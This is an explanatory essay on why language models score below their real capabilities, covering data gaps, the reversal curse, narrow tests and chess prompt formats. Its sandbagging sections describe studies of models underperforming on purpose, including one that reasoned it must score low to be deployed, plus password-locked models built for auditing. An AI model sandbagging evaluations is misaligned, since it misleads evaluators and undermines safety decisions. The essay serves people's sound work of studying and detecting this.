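# When AI models fail to show what they can do because the data lack the right examples

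## What does it mean for a model to fail to show what it can do?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of it. Companies, governments and outside researchers test these models to learn whether they can do things like write working code, solve mathematics problems or, more worryingly, help somebody make a weapon. A model's score depends partly on how the evaluator ran the test, though readers tend to attribute it to the model alone. The same model may do far better if the evaluator rewords the questions, adds a worked example or lets it run code. When a model scores below what it could reach, this is called under-elicitation. It can happen without anyone intending it, often because the training data or the test lacked the kind of example that would have brought the ability out.

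Such examples can be missing at any stage of training. In pre-training, which comes first, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text and gains most of its knowledge and skill. That text may contain a fact in only one wording. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a comparatively small set of examples. Many are demonstrations of tasks done well, which teach the model to answer questions instead of just continuing text, but they may omit a whole type of task. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, a scoring rule grades the attempts, and training shifts the model towards those that scored well. The RL problems may all share one format.

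The evaluation itself can also lack the right examples. An evaluation consists of items (the individual problems), a prompt that presents each item, a required answer format, a harness (the software that supplies tools and memory and passes text in and out) and a grader that marks the result. If the items cover only a small part of a subject, or if the prompt contains no example of the required format, a capable model can look incapable.

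### Capability and performance

A model fails to show what it can do when its performance on a particular test falls short of its capability, which is what it can do with some feasible prompt, set of tools or small amount of further training. A student who can do long division will fail an arithmetic test written in a language he cannot read, but this doesn't show that he cannot divide.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, distinguish between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs for the task. It *possesses* the capability if it would exhibit it under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the capability. For translating single words from French to English, asking the model to imitate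 a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt is not, because the dictionary would supply the translations. They call a capability hidden from a developer or auditor who does not know which prompt would elicit it, so the same capability can be hidden from one party but not another.

The definition includes "across a representative set" because a model can miss a single item through unlucky sampling, an ambiguous question or a grader that misreads the answer. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) makes this point and therefore judges capability only by stable patterns over a "slice", a group of test items with similar conditions. By the same reasoning, a single success is also weak evidence.

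*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) offers a formal version. Take a distribution $Q$ of questions, a distribution $P$ of prompts and a measure $m$ of how well model $M$ does on question $q$ under prompt $p$. The capability is present if

$$\mathbb{E}_{q \sim Q,\; p \sim P}\,[\,m(M; q, p)\,] \geq \tau,$$

that is, if average performance stays clearly above a baseline $\tau$ and survives small changes of wording. This is stricter than Greenblatt and colleagues' test in one respect. It averages over prompts, while they ask only that some reasonable prompt should work. A model that needs one unusual phrasing to do a task well would pass their test and could easily fail this one. Most of the trouble with low scores lies in the space between the two.

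A latent capability is one that the model has but does not show under the conditions tested. *The Master Key Hypothesis* counts a capability as latent if prompting or steering (directly adjusting the model's internal activity as it runs) can bring it out, and as absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. Other researchers also count capabilities that emerge after some fine-tuning as latent, but it can then be unclear whether the fine-tuning uncovered the skill or taught it.

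### Why a capability is relative to a budget

Elicitation is any method meant to make a model perform a task as well as it can. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, lists the usual methods in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*: prompting the model to plan or split up a task, giving it tools such as a command line, choosing the best of several answers, and using scaffolds that guide the model through repeated revision. The institute cites research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

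Write $s(e)$ for the model's score under elicitation method $e$, $e_0$ for the method the evaluator actually used, and $B$ for all the methods that somebody could afford. The elicitation gap is then

$$\max_{e \in B} s(e) - s(e_0).$$

The set $B$ is the elicitation budget, and the gap has no definite size until $B$ is specified. A bigger budget can raise the maximum but cannot lower it. Evaluators don't observe that maximum directly; they see only the best result among the methods they tried. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore consider it difficult to show that a model does *not* possess a capability, because a better prompt may exist that nobody has found.

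If a model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts, a single attempt will almost surely fail, but the chance of at least one success in a hundred independent attempts is $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or about 87%. Whether the model "can" solve the problem therefore depends on how many attempts it gets and whether anybody can pick out the right answer from the wrong ones. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) builds this dependence into its definitions by sorting tasks by the model's probability of answering correctly. Success is practically impossible below a lower threshold and reliable above an upper one, while results between the two vary from one attempt to the next.

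In *An Introduction to AI Sandbagging*, van der Weij and colleagues (2024) define a model's actual capability as the best performance that the best current elicitation techniques, including fine-tuning, can achieve. They acknowledge that this is impractical to measure and suggest approximating it by what a well-resourced actor could get the model to do in a given period. They also cite the safety policy that the AI company Anthropic had at the time, which counted any capability that could be reached with extra training costing less than 1% of the model's total training cost.

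Evaluators concerned with misuse set the elicitation budget according to who might misuse the model. The UK AI Security Institute notes that malicious actors differ in their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the subject and their computing resources. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Appendix 3.2 of the European Union's code of practice for AI companies similarly requires signatories to use elicitation that is at least state of the art and that matches both the abilities of potential misusers and the model's expected use. A score from a single plain prompt would not meet that standard.

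### Three explanations of a low score

Suppose a model does badly on a set of chemistry questions. The capability may be *absent*, meaning the model never learned the chemistry and no feasible prompt or light training would change the result. It may be *latent* because the data lack the right examples. In this case, the model learned the chemistry, but the questions use a notation that rarely appeared in its training, and the prompt contains no example of that notation. Or the capability may be *withheld*, meaning the model would answer correctly in other circumstances but underperforms on this test by design, either its developer's or its own.

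Van der Weij and colleagues illustrate the data explanation with two cases about a fictional company. In the first, a website has collected weaker models' answers to a well-known multiple-choice test, and these transcripts end up in the pre-training data of a stronger model. Pre-training rewards predicting text, so the stronger model learns to reproduce the weaker models' mistakes whenever it sees the test in that exact form. Its score drops although its ability does not, and a little fine-tuning would probably fix this. In the second case, the test is too narrow. Evaluators test a model's programming only in Python, which it is bad at, and people at a programming event conclude that it cannot program. A month later, somebody discovers that it is very good in other languages. The post notes that, strictly speaking, this model did not underperform. People drew a conclusion about programming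 in general from a test of Python.

Both cases depend on data coverage, which is how far a set of training or test examples includes the kinds of task, wording, format and difficulty that matter. A data gap is a kind of example that is missing from the set, or nearly so. Machine-learning papers also use "coverage" on its own to mean either the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of many samples or the probability that a model already assigns to good answers. Both of these measure the model's output, so they can easily differ from data coverage. For example, a model may solve most geometry problems at least once in a hundred samples even though its fine-tuning set contains no geometry.

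Benign under-elicitation occurs when a model scores below its capability without doing so strategically. Missing examples are one cause, but refusals, weak tools and small compute budgets can also cause it.

### Sandbagging

Researchers call the withheld case sandbagging, a term from competitive sport, where a sandbagger plays below his real ability to gain an advantage later. Van der Weij and colleagues define sandbagging as "strategic underperformance on an evaluation". "Strategic" excludes accidents such as the stray transcripts, and "underperformance" means that the model's actual capability is significantly higher than what it shows. "Evaluation" limits the term to tests, specifically tests of what a model *can* do. Feigning good behaviour on a test of what a model *would* do is a different problem. The strategy may come from the AI system itself or from its developer, who might, for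 instance, want to get a persuasive model past a regulator.

Researchers have induced a model to underperform deliberately. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a sceptical review of research on AI scheming, describes a study in which researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematical research and a secondary instruction saying that it would not be deployed if it got more than half of the answers right. The model did worse with that instruction than without it, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. A lack of the right examples in the data would not explain the difference, since the model and the questions stayed the same.

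Papers define sandbagging differently, though. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for a model that conceals its true capabilities, including when a developer causes this by mistake, for example through a shallow attempt to make the model unlearn something dangerous. Van der Weij and colleagues' definition excludes such mistakes because they aren't strategic. I don't think the disagreement over the word matters much, but the cases do differ in whether somebody or something gains from the low score, since nobody gains when the cause is a mistake.

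### Where a shortage of examples fits among the failures

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates missing data from deliberate underperformance in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025). He asks how people might fail to get AI systems to do alignment research (work on making AI systems behave as people intend) at the level of top human experts. He first sets aside systems that are not capable of such research. For capable systems, he distinguishes failures that involve scheming, in which the AI works against its overseers in pursuit of power, from failures that do not. Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, falls under scheming, as does active sabotage.

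Carlsmith puts evaluation failures, in which people cannot judge the work well enough to train for it, on the other side, along with two kinds of scarcity. Data-scarcity is a lack of examples of good work and of experts to give feedback, which he raises as a concern because alignment is a young field. "Shlep-scarcity" is a lack of the tedious effort a particular task requires, such as building the right scaffold. He later classes both as resource problems, along with shortages of time, computing power and staff. On this account, a capable and fully cooperative model can still fail at a task, and the remedy is to supply what is missing. Carlsmith adds that real failures can combine several of these causes, so evidence of a data gap does not by itself rule out sandbagging.

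### Password-locked models

To test a method of elicitation, researchers need a model whose true ability they already know. Natural cases are scarce, so Greenblatt and colleagues manufactured them. A password-locked model performs weakly unless its prompt contains a set phrase. To make one, they collected the answers of a weak model to a set of ordinary prompts, and the answers of a strong model to prompts with the password added at both ends. They then trained a single model to imitate both:

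$$D = \{(x, y) : y \sim \pi_{\text{weak}}(x)\} \;\cup\; \{(\text{pwd} + x + \text{pwd},\, y) : y \sim \pi_{\text{strong}}(x)\}.$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is an answer, and $\pi_{\text{weak}}$ and $\pi_{\text{strong}}$ are the two models that supply the answers. In the programming experiments, the locked model had seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the weak model it imitated had one billion. An experimenter can try to recover the strong performance without the password and compare the result with the score the locked model gets with the password.

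Taylor and colleagues, who used the same technique, counted underperformance as proven only if the password raised the model's score on at least one task by at least 10 percentage points and the increase was statistically significant. The password also could not contain any hint about how to solve the task. This standard rules out a model that has lost the ability.

The ordinary-prompt half of the training set deliberately teaches a strong model to give a weak model's answers, as the stray transcripts did by accident in van der Weij and colleagues' invented case. Password-locked models are therefore useful for studying data gaps as well as sandbagging, though they are an imperfect stand-in for both. Taylor and colleagues caution that such models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag because of goals of their own. A natural data gap may also be harder to close than a password lock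 is to remove, since a locked model has practised strong answers to the same kind of task and a model with a gap in its data may never have done so.

### What a mistaken low score costs

When a test underestimates a dangerous capability, the model looks safer than it is. Developers use such tests to decide which safeguards a model needs, and Taylor and colleagues warn that underestimation could lead them to deploy it with too few, while users and outside parties remain unaware of the risk. The cause of the low score hardly matters here, because someone misusing the model who finds the missing example gains the same capability whether the model had withheld it or the evaluator had failed to bring it out.

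When a model fails to show a useful capability, people lose the work it could have done for them. In the invented case of the Python test, the participants abandoned projects that the model could have helped them finish. The stakes are far higher in Carlsmith's case, where AI systems able to do expert-level safety research exist but people fail to elicit it. The work is then left to human researchers, who are slow and scarce, while AI development speeds up.

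## How can training leave a skill or fact in a model but out of reach?

A skill or fact can end up out of reach in a model even if nobody deliberately locks it. A model can predict its training text extremely well while storing a fact in a form that no question will retrieve. Much depends on details of the data. In 2023 and 2024, four groups of researchers each varied or measured one of these details: how many wordings of a fact the text contains, which part of the fact comes first, how fully the labels describe the pictures, and how often a task comes up. In some of their experiments the missing examples left a capability latent, while in others the capability never formed, even though the model had memorized everything it would have needed.

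### Facts a model can recite but not use

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people so that they would know exactly what a model had read about each one. Every person had a unique name and six attributes: date of birth, city of birth, university, subject, employer and the employer's city. In the basic version, the training text held one six-sentence biography per person, which gave the attributes in that order and used the name only at the start. They trained small language models from scratch on all the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of the people ("Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?"), and then asked the same questions about the other half. The models had never seen questions about this second half, so they had to draw on the biographies to answer correctly.

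The models memorized the biographies almost perfectly, predicting how an attribute began more than 99% of the time when given the text before it. With full fine-tuning, they also learned the practised questions. But their accuracy on questions about the other half of the people averaged only 9.7%. They did much better on dates of birth (33%), which always came straight after the name, than on most other attributes. Allen-Zhu and Li tried a larger model (682 million parameters), up to 1,350 passes over the biographies and many fine-tuning settings, but none of these fixed the problem.

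Accuracy rose to 96.6% when each person had five biographies that gave the same facts in different wordings and sentence orders. Five rewordings in the usual order raised it to only 41%, and five reshufflings of the same sentences raised it to 70%. When each person had only one biography, shuffling its sentences once lowered accuracy slightly, to 4.4%, presumably because the model still saw only one order for each person and the date of birth no longer reliably followed the name.

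To see why order matters so much, write $n$ for the name and $a_1, \dots, a_6$ for the attributes. Pre-training on a fixed-order biography teaches the model

$$P(a_5 \mid n, a_1, a_2, a_3, a_4),$$

the probability of the employer given everything before it. A question about the employer requires $P(a_5 \mid n)$, and a model can predict the biography perfectly without ever learning this.

Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to check what their models had learned. Probes are simple classifiers that try to read a fact off a model's internal activity, including facts the model never states. They placed probes at several points in each biography. For models that had seen one biography per person, a probe for the employer scored about 2% until the position just before the employer's name, where it jumped to nearly 100%. The model had tied the employer to all the text before it, for example linking Meta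 to a particular birth date and a communications degree from MIT as well as to the person. For models that had seen five shuffled rewordings, the probes could read nearly all six attributes at the earliest position, before the biography had mentioned any of them. Shuffling sometimes puts the employer right after the person's name, which leaves the name as the only cue.

Fine-tuning on questions about half of the people comes too late to change this. The questions teach the model what a question looks like and what the answers are for those people, but nothing in them trains it to link the other 50,000 employers to the right names. The failure does not seem to come from fine-tuning overwriting the biographies, because accuracy barely improved when Allen-Zhu and Li froze the original parameters and trained only a small addition to them. A separate probe given only the person's name predicted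 quite closely how well each model would do after fine-tuning. Mixing the questions into pre-training did work. Accuracy on people the questions didn't cover reached 86.6% with only one biography each, though questions made up 80% of the entries, far more than in ordinary training data.

The model lacked the ability to answer questions about these people, even under a definition of capability that allows some further training. The facts were latent in a narrower sense. Each attribute followed reliably from the text before it, so a prompt that opened a biography the way the training text did should get the model to produce the rest, including the employer. An evaluator who only asked questions would probably conclude that the training data had never included the person.

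Varied examples about some people can help a model answer questions about others. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 invented "celebrities", with five varied biographies each, and fine-tuned the model only on questions about the celebrities. In one setting, accuracy on the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although their own biographies had not changed. With more natural biographies written by the language model Llama, it rose from 10.0% to 76.3%. Adding general text from Wikipedia and books did not have this effect. Apparently the model needs enough text of a similar form to learn to store facts under names, and it then does so for everyone. This may be why models trained on the web can often answer questions about people mentioned on only a few pages.

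Allen-Zhu and Li later found similar results with a billion-parameter model and 20 million people. They also report that Jiang and colleagues confirmed the pattern in a version of Llama that had already gone through ordinary pre-training. They advise developers to have a small model rewrite rare but important documents before pre-training. The small model doesn't need to have learned the facts, because it only has to vary the wording.

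### Facts that run in one direction

All of these biographies put the name before the facts, so even the varied ones give a model no practice at going from a fact to a name. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested this direction in *The Reversal Curse*. They had the language model GPT-4 invent celebrities and descriptions of them, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". Thirty facts put the name first, and thirty put the description first. Another thirty appeared in both orders, to show the model that such facts can run either way. They added 30 paraphrases of each fact without changing its order, then fine-tuned GPT-3, an earlier language model, on the whole set.

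When a question followed the order of the training sentences, the largest GPT-3 gave the right description 50.0% of the time and the right name 96.7% of the time. When the question reversed that order, accuracy fell to 0.1% or less. Given a description in a reversed question, models at every size from 350 million to 175 billion parameters assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random wrong one. The failure persisted with a dataset of 40,000 sentences, other training settings and a different family of models.

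Yet nearly all of the same models scored 100% at reversing a fact when the prompt contained it along with three worked examples. They had the general skill of reversing a statement but lacked a stored link from the description back to the name.

The reversed fact is not latent by Greenblatt and colleagues' test, because a prompt that contains the fact supplies the answer. However, an evaluator with a list of thirty candidates could ask the model to describe each one, then pick out the person who directed the film, since the model can often recall the fact in the forward direction. Without such a list, the reversed fact is absent for practical purposes.

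Berglund and colleagues suggest an explanation. When a training step adjusts a model on "A is B", the adjustment depends on how well the model predicted B from A, and nothing in it rewards predicting A from B later. In principle the forward fact settles the reverse one, since Bayes' rule gives

$$P(A \mid B) = \frac{P(B \mid A)\,P(A)}{P(B)},$$

but next-word prediction doesn't make a model carry out this calculation.

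For real people the evidence is more tentative. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it named the celebrity child only 33% of the time, even when Berglund and colleagues counted one success in ten attempts as correct. They could not see GPT-4's training data, and OpenAI may have trained it to avoid giving out information about individuals. But Llama models without such training were also much better at naming the parent than the child. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, observe that the problem persists even after training on trillions of words and word pieces, because most things come up rarely in text, while a few come up constantly. A rarely mentioned fact may well appear in only one order.

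A model that does not infer "B is A" from "A is B" has not necessarily failed. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) cautions that the reverse statement does not always follow. Every poodle is a dog, for instance, but not every dog is a poodle. A fair test therefore has to use the proper inverse of a relation, such as "child of" for "parent of".

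Most known fixes change the training. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model that learns by filling in blanks, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. It also reports that a modified form of fine-tuning raised Llama's score by about 70 points. Golovneva and colleagues trained on every text twice, once forwards and once with the words in reverse order but names and similar units intact. For the same amount of computing, this did far better on reversal tasks than standard training.

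*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) repeated the comparison on four sets of invented facts. Models given ordinary next-word training again scored near 0%, although the data contained many other facts in both directions. In one set, the training text left out only 200 of 40,000 statements. With the celebrity biographies, by contrast, varied examples about other people were enough.

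Two kinds of training did better. One hides words in a sentence and has the model fill them in from the context on both sides. The other keeps next-word prediction but gives the model a copy of the sentence with words hidden, followed by the full sentence, so the model has to predict the missing name with the description already in its context. Coda-Forno and colleagues then repeated both without ever hiding the name that the reversed question asks for.

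| Type of fact | Filling in hidden words | Next-word prediction after a masked copy | Either method, name never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

On the nonsense words and celebrities, the two methods used different models, so the gap between their results is hard to interpret. The zero scores are much clearer. A model learned to go from B to A only if training at some point made it predict A from B.

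Coda-Forno and colleagues also examined the repaired models' internal states to see whether the two directions had merged into a single fact. The states for a fact and its reverse remained far apart, and a simple classifier could not reliably distinguish these pairs from certain other pairs of facts. They conclude that the models probably store two separate entries, though their test would miss a more complicated connection. If so, the fix teaches a second fact rather than unlocking one already there, which strengthens the case that the original models lacked the reversed fact.

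### Concepts that form before prompts can reach them

It is hard to watch a capability form in a large language model because the training data are too big to control. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) used much simpler models, image generators trained on tiny pictures of coloured shapes. Each prompt was a short list of numbers specifying properties such as colour and size. The training set contained large red, large blue and small red circles, and the test was to draw a small blue one. To succeed, the model had to treat colour and size as separate concepts and combine them in a way it had never seen. A separate classifier judged the pictures.

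Park and colleagues found that a property they call concept signal governs how fast a model learns a concept. Suppose a process $\mathcal{G}$ turns a list of concept values $z$ into a picture. The signal of concept $i$ is

$$\sigma_i = \left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{G}(z)}{\partial z_i}\right|,$$

which measures how much the picture changes when that one value changes. If the "red" and "blue" in the data are both close to purple, changing the colour value hardly changes any pixels, so the model gains little from learning about colour. When Park and colleagues increased the contrast between the colours, the models learned colour in fewer training steps, and the same went for size. Where one concept had a much stronger signal, a model at first got that concept right and the other wrong when asked for a small blue circle. Later its behaviour turned quite suddenly towards the correct combination.

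The turn came before ordinary prompts worked. Park and colleagues saved copies of the models throughout training and tried three ways of getting each copy to produce a small blue circle. With the ordinary prompt, some of the five training runs reached nearly 100% success after about 8,000 steps, and others never did. The second method, called overprompting, asks for a stronger blue by exaggerating the colour numbers in the prompt, for example from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7). The third, steering, adds the component for "blue" to the model's internal activity. Overprompting and steering both worked in all five runs from about 6,000 steps, and none of the three methods worked before then.

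This is a clear case of a latent capability. The model lacked the ability early in training and had it in latent form from about step 6,000, but ordinary prompts revealed it only later or not at all. Overprompting changes only the prompt, so a tester could use it without access to the model's internals. After step 6,000, the model mainly had to learn how to connect prompts to concepts it had already formed. Park and colleagues supported this by moving the prompt-reading part of a fully trained model into copies saved earlier in training. These copies began to succeed at about the same step as with the other two methods.

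The gap could be much longer with photographs of celebrities' faces. One model had to combine "female" with "wearing a hat" for the first time. Ordinary prompts never produced the combination in 2 million training steps, and the model mostly drew women without hats. Steering, however, could produce it from around 500,000 steps. Someone testing only with prompts would have concluded at every stage that the model lacked the capability.

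Incomplete labels make such gaps worse. People who caption a picture of a strawberry rarely mention that it is red, so a model has little to help it separate the fruit from the colour. Park and colleagues show that a leading image generator of the time drew a red strawberry when asked for a yellow one. They then trained models on red circles, blue circles and red triangles, hid the word "red" in some of the triangle labels, and asked for a blue triangle. As they altered more labels, the models took longer to learn, and the triangles changed from blue through purple to red.

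Park and colleagues acknowledge that their concepts are simple and that most of their data are artificial. They hypothesize that large language models also acquire capabilities some time before ordinary prompts can reveal them. They point out that step-by-step prompting greatly improved language models' scores on a well-known set of tasks that the models had done badly on. This fits the hypothesis, but nobody could watch those capabilities form the way Park and colleagues could with the circles.

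### Common and rare versions of the same task

Training text also contains some tasks far more often than others. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked whether this affects scores when the tasks are equally hard. Their best example is the shift cipher, which encodes a message by moving every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of one, "How" becomes "Ipx". All 25 shifts need the same procedure, but McCoy and colleagues found that shifts of one, three and 13 are the most common in a large public collection of web text. A shift of one is the obvious choice for explaining the idea, Julius Caesar used a shift of three, and people use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers on web forums.

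GPT-4 had 100 ordinary sentences to decode at each shift, and the prompt told it which shift to use and included an example. It decoded 82% correctly with a shift of one and 76% with a shift of three, but only 2% with a shift of two. It got at least 50% right with a shift of 13 and less than 3% with each of the remaining shifts. If larger shifts were harder because they need more counting, accuracy with a shift of two would fall between the results for one and three, and accuracy with a shift of 13 would be lower than with most others.

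The same pattern appeared in other pairs of tasks. GPT-4 scored 76% at forming a word from the first letters of a list of words and 3% at forming one from the second letters. It scored 33% at multiplying a number by 9/5 and adding 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, and 0% at multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31. It scored 80% at sorting words alphabetically and 32% at sorting them in reverse, and web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order. But texts mention ascending and descending order about equally often, and GPT-4 scored 82% and 80% at sorting numbers in those orders.

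This evidence is correlational, since McCoy and colleagues did not control GPT-4's training data and used public web text as a stand-in for it. The match is also imperfect, because GPT-4 did better with shifts of one and three than with a shift of 13, which is by far the most common in their collection. They suggest that the actual training data may have contained a different mix of documents. Still, the pattern held for all seven pairs of tasks they compared, and it's hard to think of another explanation that would fit ciphers, sorting and temperature conversion alike.

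It is harder to tell whether GPT-4 had a latent ability to decode a shift of two. McCoy and colleagues claim that rare tasks are harder for these models, but explicitly do not claim that the models are incapable of them. They mostly used basic prompts and note that more elaborate ones can raise accuracy substantially. GPT-4 seemed to have the component skills, since it spelled 99.9% of single words correctly in a separate test and could decode other shifts. But it may have learned each common shift as a separate table of letters, which would not help with a shift of two. The ability seems more likely to have been latent than absent, but a score of 2% from a basic prompt can't establish that.

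A year later, many of the same researchers tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems in steps before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that it did about equally well on the common and rare versions of the original tasks. When asked to form words from second letters, it succeeded 99.9% of the time. OpenAI probably didn't train it specifically on second letters, so the improvement suggests that general practice at working in steps can make up for a shortage of examples of a specific task. The result doesn't prove that GPT-4 could have done the same, since o1-preview is a different model with different training.

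Frequency still had an effect, though. When every word in a list began with the letter i, which makes sorting harder, o1-preview again did substantially better at alphabetical order than at reverse order. With ciphers, a gap between shifts of 13 and 12 reappeared when the decoded message was an unlikely string of words. The model's hidden reasoning was also far longer for second-letter words than for first-letter ones, although its accuracy was nearly the same. An evaluator who capped reasoning length might therefore find an accuracy gap that would not appear without the cap. These results are from 2024, and models have improved greatly since, so the results are a poor guide to the size of the gaps in 2026.

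### Blocked access and failed learning

GPT-4's 2% on a shift of two and GPT-3's 0% on a reversed fact probably have different causes, though they would look much the same in a table of results. Some data gaps leave an ability intact but hard to reach with the usual prompt. A stronger prompt, steering or more room for reasoning can bring it out. Other gaps stop a usable ability from forming, because nothing in training pushed the model to link the cue to the answer. A prompt then can't provide the link without also giving away the answer. Further training may build the link, but the model has then learned something new.

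The biographies don't fit neatly into either category, since the model could complete a familiar paragraph about a person but fail on a direct question, such as where the person works. The question of whether the model knows the fact has no single answer, so it helps to ask whether a particular cue produces a particular response.

Missing information in training labels can make an ability hard to reach or prevent the model from learning it, depending on how much is missing. When Park and colleagues hid the word "red" in half of the labels for red triangles, ordinary prompts for a blue triangle still failed in three of five runs after 2,000 steps, while overprompting reached 100% after about 1,000. The models had the ability, but the incomplete labels had made it harder to reach. When the researchers hid the word in all of the labels, the models drew only red triangles, because nothing in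 the training data separated the shape from the colour. They compared overprompting with ordinary prompts only when half of the labels were incomplete, so it remains unclear how many labels must be incomplete before the ability is absent rather than latent.

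## How can a test miss a capability the model has?

A test can miss a capability that the model fully learned in training. The test items may leave out the type of task the model is good at, or present it in a different format or language from the one in which the model learned the skill. The items may also be mostly too easy or mostly too hard, which makes it difficult to tell from the score where the model's ability ends.

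### Task types that no item covers

Suppose a capability shows on a share $p$ of all the tasks an evaluator might set. A task drawn at random misses it with probability $1-p$, so $n$ independent draws all miss it with probability

$$(1-p)^n.$$

If $p$ is 1%, a test of 100 items misses the capability entirely 37% of the time. For a 95% chance of including at least one relevant item, the evaluator needs $0.99^n \leq 0.05$, which gives

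$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1,$$

or 299 items. The number grows roughly as $3/p$, so a capability that shows on one task in a thousand takes about 3,000 items.

Even then, the evaluator may not notice the capability. On a test of 299 items, one correct answer raises the score by only a third of a percentage point, which looks like luck. An evaluator who wants at least five relevant items, enough to start seeing a pattern, needs a test of a little over 900 items for the same 95% chance.

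These figures are optimistic because they assume that test items are a random sample of all the tasks that matter. In practice, people write items about what they know or what a computer can grade. If nobody writes a certain type of item, adding more items in the same way will never include it.

A test can miss capabilities in subjects its tasks don't cover. METR, a research organisation that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks, has this problem. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task (in human experts' working time) that a model has an even chance of completing. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), a METR report, lists as an important limitation that the original tasks all involved software engineering or research, although AI abilities vary greatly between types of task. METR therefore applied the method to other areas, including self-driving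 and the use of ordinary computer programs, and found that horizons grew similarly over time but differed in absolute length. On its tracker page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR says it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

A test that leaves out a type of task can hide a model's weaknesses as easily as its strengths. METR's tasks are self-contained, well specified and gradable by software. METR reports that AI agents did worse on messier tasks and that their performance dropped substantially under holistic grading. Adding messier, holistically graded tasks would probably lower the models' scores.

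Repeating a test's items doesn't make up for missing ones. METR runs each task six times. It reports that GPT-5, whose time horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A small test that happened to include only the tasks GPT-5 always failed would show no ability at two-hour work, however many times the evaluator ran it.

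### Chess and the format of the question

Chess is an unusually clear case of a format gap, because an engine can judge the play and the games have a standard notation. Early results looked like a lack of ability. Slatton (2023) tried to build a chess player on GPT-4, giving it long instructions, descriptions of the board and room to reason step by step. It lost badly to an engine that looked only one move ahead, and he reported that GPT could not play chess.

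In September 2023 he took that back. OpenAI had released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, and he found that it played chess at around 1800 Elo, the rating of a strong club player. It easily beat the chess engine Stockfish at a level he estimated at 1700, lost respectably at a level he estimated at 2000, and never attempted an illegal move. The new model was a completion model, which continues whatever text it receives. The models that had failed were chat models, which are trained further to answer messages in a conversation.

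The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini describes getting chess moves from the completion model with a prompt that looks like the top of a game record. The prompt names Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen as the players, gives them ratings of 2900 and 2800, and ends with White's first move. The model plays Black by predicting the next move. The user then adds White's reply to the record and asks for another prediction. Carlini played a few dozen games in positions that, he says, had never occurred online, and the model still played remarkably well, so it can't have been reciting whole games from memory.

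The blogger Dynomight brought the puzzle to wider attention in November 2024 by playing a range of models against Stockfish on its lower settings. A small three-billion-parameter Llama model lost all 50 of its games, according to the technology site Dataconomy, and much larger open models did only slightly better. Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024) reports that the one surprise was gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which played competitively. It was already an old model, yet newer chat models that were better at most other things played terribly.

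Readers quickly suspected that the format was the problem. In the forum thread *Rauno's Shortform*, one commenter objected that Dynomight had prompted base models (models with only pre-training) with instructions, which isn't how people normally use them. Another claim relayed in the same thread was that chat models could still play chess fairly well, but the format of their inputs and outputs kept them from using the ability.

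Dynomight's second post, a week after the first, largely supported this. In the programmer Simon Willison's (2024) summary, its theory is that a completion model naturally produces good next moves, and that recasting the task as a conversation makes the results much worse. After much work on the prompt, Dynomight got the chat model GPT-4o to play almost as well as the old completion model. The two changes that helped most were including three examples of inputs with valid moves and the expected outputs, and having the model repeat the whole sequence of moves before giving its next one. The repetition probably worked because the model was then continuing a game record, much as the completion model did.

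Three examples can't teach a model to play chess at that level, so GPT-4o must already have had the skill. Willison thinks it likely came from the training data. OpenAI had disclosed in a 2023 paper that GPT-4's pre-training data included chess games as sequences of moves, and only games between players rated 1800 or higher. GPT-4o may well have learned from similar data, though the disclosure covers only GPT-4. Willison noted that no other company's model had shown a talent for chess at the time. If those companies hadn't trained on such games, a Llama model's losses had a different cause from GPT-4o's early losses, even though both models looked bad at chess.

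The format also changed the ranking. An old model scored far above its successors with the first prompt, but only slightly above one of them with the second. Someone using the first test to choose a model would mostly have learned which one suited the prompt.

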